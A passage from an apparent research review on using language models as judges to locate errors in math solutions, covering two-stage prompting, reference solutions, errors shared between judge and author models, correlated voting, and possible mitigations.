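Even with a correct solution in the prompt, no model located more than about two thirds of the errors in school problems or half of those in competition problems. The corrected version helped most models further, particularly on PRM800K, where the solutions are longer. Srivatsa and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which errors the models would locate. Its most informative feature was how closely the reference matched the student's work up to the first error.

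These results are evidence against making the first stage fully independent. The corrected version is useful because it follows the student's method, which the model can follow only if it sees the student's work. In PedCoT's first stage, the model has to guess the method. SelfCheck's one-sentence aim is a compromise between independence and a close match.

However, the rewriting model also had a correct reference solution, so its answer did not depend entirely on the student's. Most two-stage checks have no such reference. Srivatsa and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Li and colleagues (2024), in which the model corrects the student's solution without a reference. The success of that method depended on whether the model could solve the problem itself.

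The gains may also have causes other than matching the student's method. The final prompt required only a step number, so a model with no reference had no room to reason in writing, while a model asked to rewrite the solution first could work through all of it. The rewrite was also supposed to change only the wrong parts, so its first difference from the original should reveal the error, which would mean the model does most of the checking during the rewrite. Every solution contained an error, so the experiment can't show whether a corrected version leads to fewer false alarms.

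Srivatsa and colleagues found that models' ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to their ability to locate the error in a solution to it. This seems to contradict Krumdick and colleagues, but the tasks differed. Krumdick's judges could reason before deciding whether a response was correct, whereas Srivatsa's models had to give a step number immediately, which may have kept them from using their ability to solve the problem.

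### Errors carried over from earlier steps

The earlier steps in PedCoT's first request may be wrong. In the circle problem used to illustrate SelfCheck, step 5 wrongly gave (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4. If the judge missed this error, its first request for step 6 would contain the wrong equation, so a careful model would predict a circle of radius 3/2. The solver's step 6 has that radius, so it would pass, and step 7 would pass for the same reason.

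The model might instead spot the mistake in step 5 while predicting step 6, and give a radius of 3. The judge would then fail step 6, even though it follows from step 5. It would correctly reject the solution but place the error in step 6 instead of step 5.

No published experiment seems to measure how often either of these happens in two-stage prompting. The nearest evidence is the poor performance of Qwen2.5-72B-Math in the table. Srivatsa and colleagues found that its corrected solutions often left the student's first error in place, then added false deductions to reach the reference's final answer. In the example they print, the model could solve the faulty step correctly on its own.

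That is a fairly clear case of a visible error preventing a model from doing something it could otherwise do. It differs somewhat from an inherited error in PedCoT, because Qwen had the wrong step itself in its context and was trying to edit it. The other five models also had the wrong step in context, yet in a hand-checked sample their corrections were right at least 93% of the time, compared with 70% for Qwen.

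### Mistakes that the judge and the author share

In the worked example, the judge misses only errors that it shares with the author. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, compared 18 models from six families to test whether different models share more errors than one would expect.

Two models will often fail the same hard questions even if they have nothing in common, so the comparison has to allow for difficulty. Kuai and colleagues estimate it from how many of the other models fail each question, then estimate each model's chance of failing a question that hard. Suppose two models each fail 10% of the questions at some level of difficulty. If their failures were independent, both would fail about 1% of them. The researchers' index for models i and j averages the excess over T questions:

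index = (1/T) Σ easinessʷ × (Yᵢ Yⱼ − pᵢ pⱼ)

Y is 1 if a model fails the question and 0 otherwise, p is the estimated chance that it fails, and easiness is the share of other models that got the question right. Easy questions get extra weight, set by the exponent w, because two models failing the same easy question is better evidence of a shared blind spot than two models failing the same hard one.

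A second measure is whether two models that both fail a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong option more often than the option's general popularity would predict. This is closer to s in the worked example, because a judge misses an error when its own mistake matches the author's.

Both measures showed significant dependence between models. In pairs with more dependence, the judge also tended to endorse too many of the other model's wrong answers. The correlations were 0.51 and 0.52 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and 0.44 and 0.46 on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. These moderate correlations are what one would expect if shared errors caused the bad endorsements, but they don't prove causation.

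*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar overlap between the errors of a separate decision model and those of three language models that graded work against a rubric. The decision model made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median verdict of the three language models repeated 73 of them. Rubric grades are partly a matter of opinion, so some of these shared errors may reflect doubtful human grades rather than a weakness the models share.

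### What might reduce the damage

Using a different model for the first stage can reduce shared errors, but it is a clear improvement only if that model is about as skilled as the original. In the second case of the worked example, if a different model repeated only a quarter of the author's mistakes instead of half, the judge would miss 2 errors instead of 4. But if that model were also right on only 80% of the correct steps, false alarms would double from 8 to 16.

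Using a model with a different name doesn't guarantee different mistakes either, so it would be better to measure the dependence between the models' errors first. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges whose failures overlapped with those of the model under review or of the other judges. This weighting was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote.

Another option is to sample several first-stage analyses and take the majority. If three samples were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right 97% of the time, and the 8 false alarms would fall to about 2. On the hard steps, where each sample is right 60% of the time, the majority would be right only 65% of the time even if errors were independent, so sampling would do little to reduce misses.

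Samples from one model are also far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports an experiment in which judges gave repeated verdicts on pairs of responses. On one data set, the correlation between a judge's errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. If a judge is right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent votes would be right 94% of the time. By the paper's formula, the majority would be right only 80% of the time at a correlation of 0.95, and 81% at 0.7.

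One example is Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. It is an odd example, because independent votes should lower the accuracy of a judge that is right less than half the time, here to about 43%. The stronger evidence is that predictions based on the measured correlation came within 2 percentage points of the observed accuracy every time, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9. Mixing model families also improved accuracy less than it would have if the votes were independent. All of these votes were verdicts, though, and first-stage analyses might vary more.

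Code can remove calculation slips from the first stage. A program that multiplies 7 by 8 returns 56, even if the author wrote 54. This would help most with problems like those in the arithmetic part of BIG-Bench Mistake, where calculations are nearly the whole task. Srivatsa and colleagues report that a calculator could easily have prevented only 12.8% of the errors in VtG. Misunderstandings of the question account for 28.6%, and missing or extra quantities for another 24%. If the model misreads the question, its program will calculate the wrong thing.

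Comparing results by code can also be too rigid. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a program scored how models called software tools, and a human annotator checked 120 of the records. The annotator agreed with the program 92.5% to 98.3% of the time on three of the four measures, but only 82.5% of the time on argument structure, because the program penalised valid extra arguments. A program for checking algebra would need to recognise equivalent expressions even when they are written differently.

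The judge could also have a "not comparable" label, like SelfCheck's "not directly related", for steps that take a different route from its own analysis. This should reduce false alarms from unexpected methods, but the judge might also use the label for real errors. In the first case of the worked example, suppose the judge gave this label to 4 of the 8 false alarms and 4 of the 19 real catches. Someone would then have to check those 8 steps by another method. Half of them would be wrong, so treating the label as a pass would raise the misses from 1 to 5.

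People need this option too. Krumdick and colleagues let their analysts answer "Not Sure", even though the analysts had a human-written reference for every question. For 13% of the items, the analysts either reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure, and the researchers left those items out.
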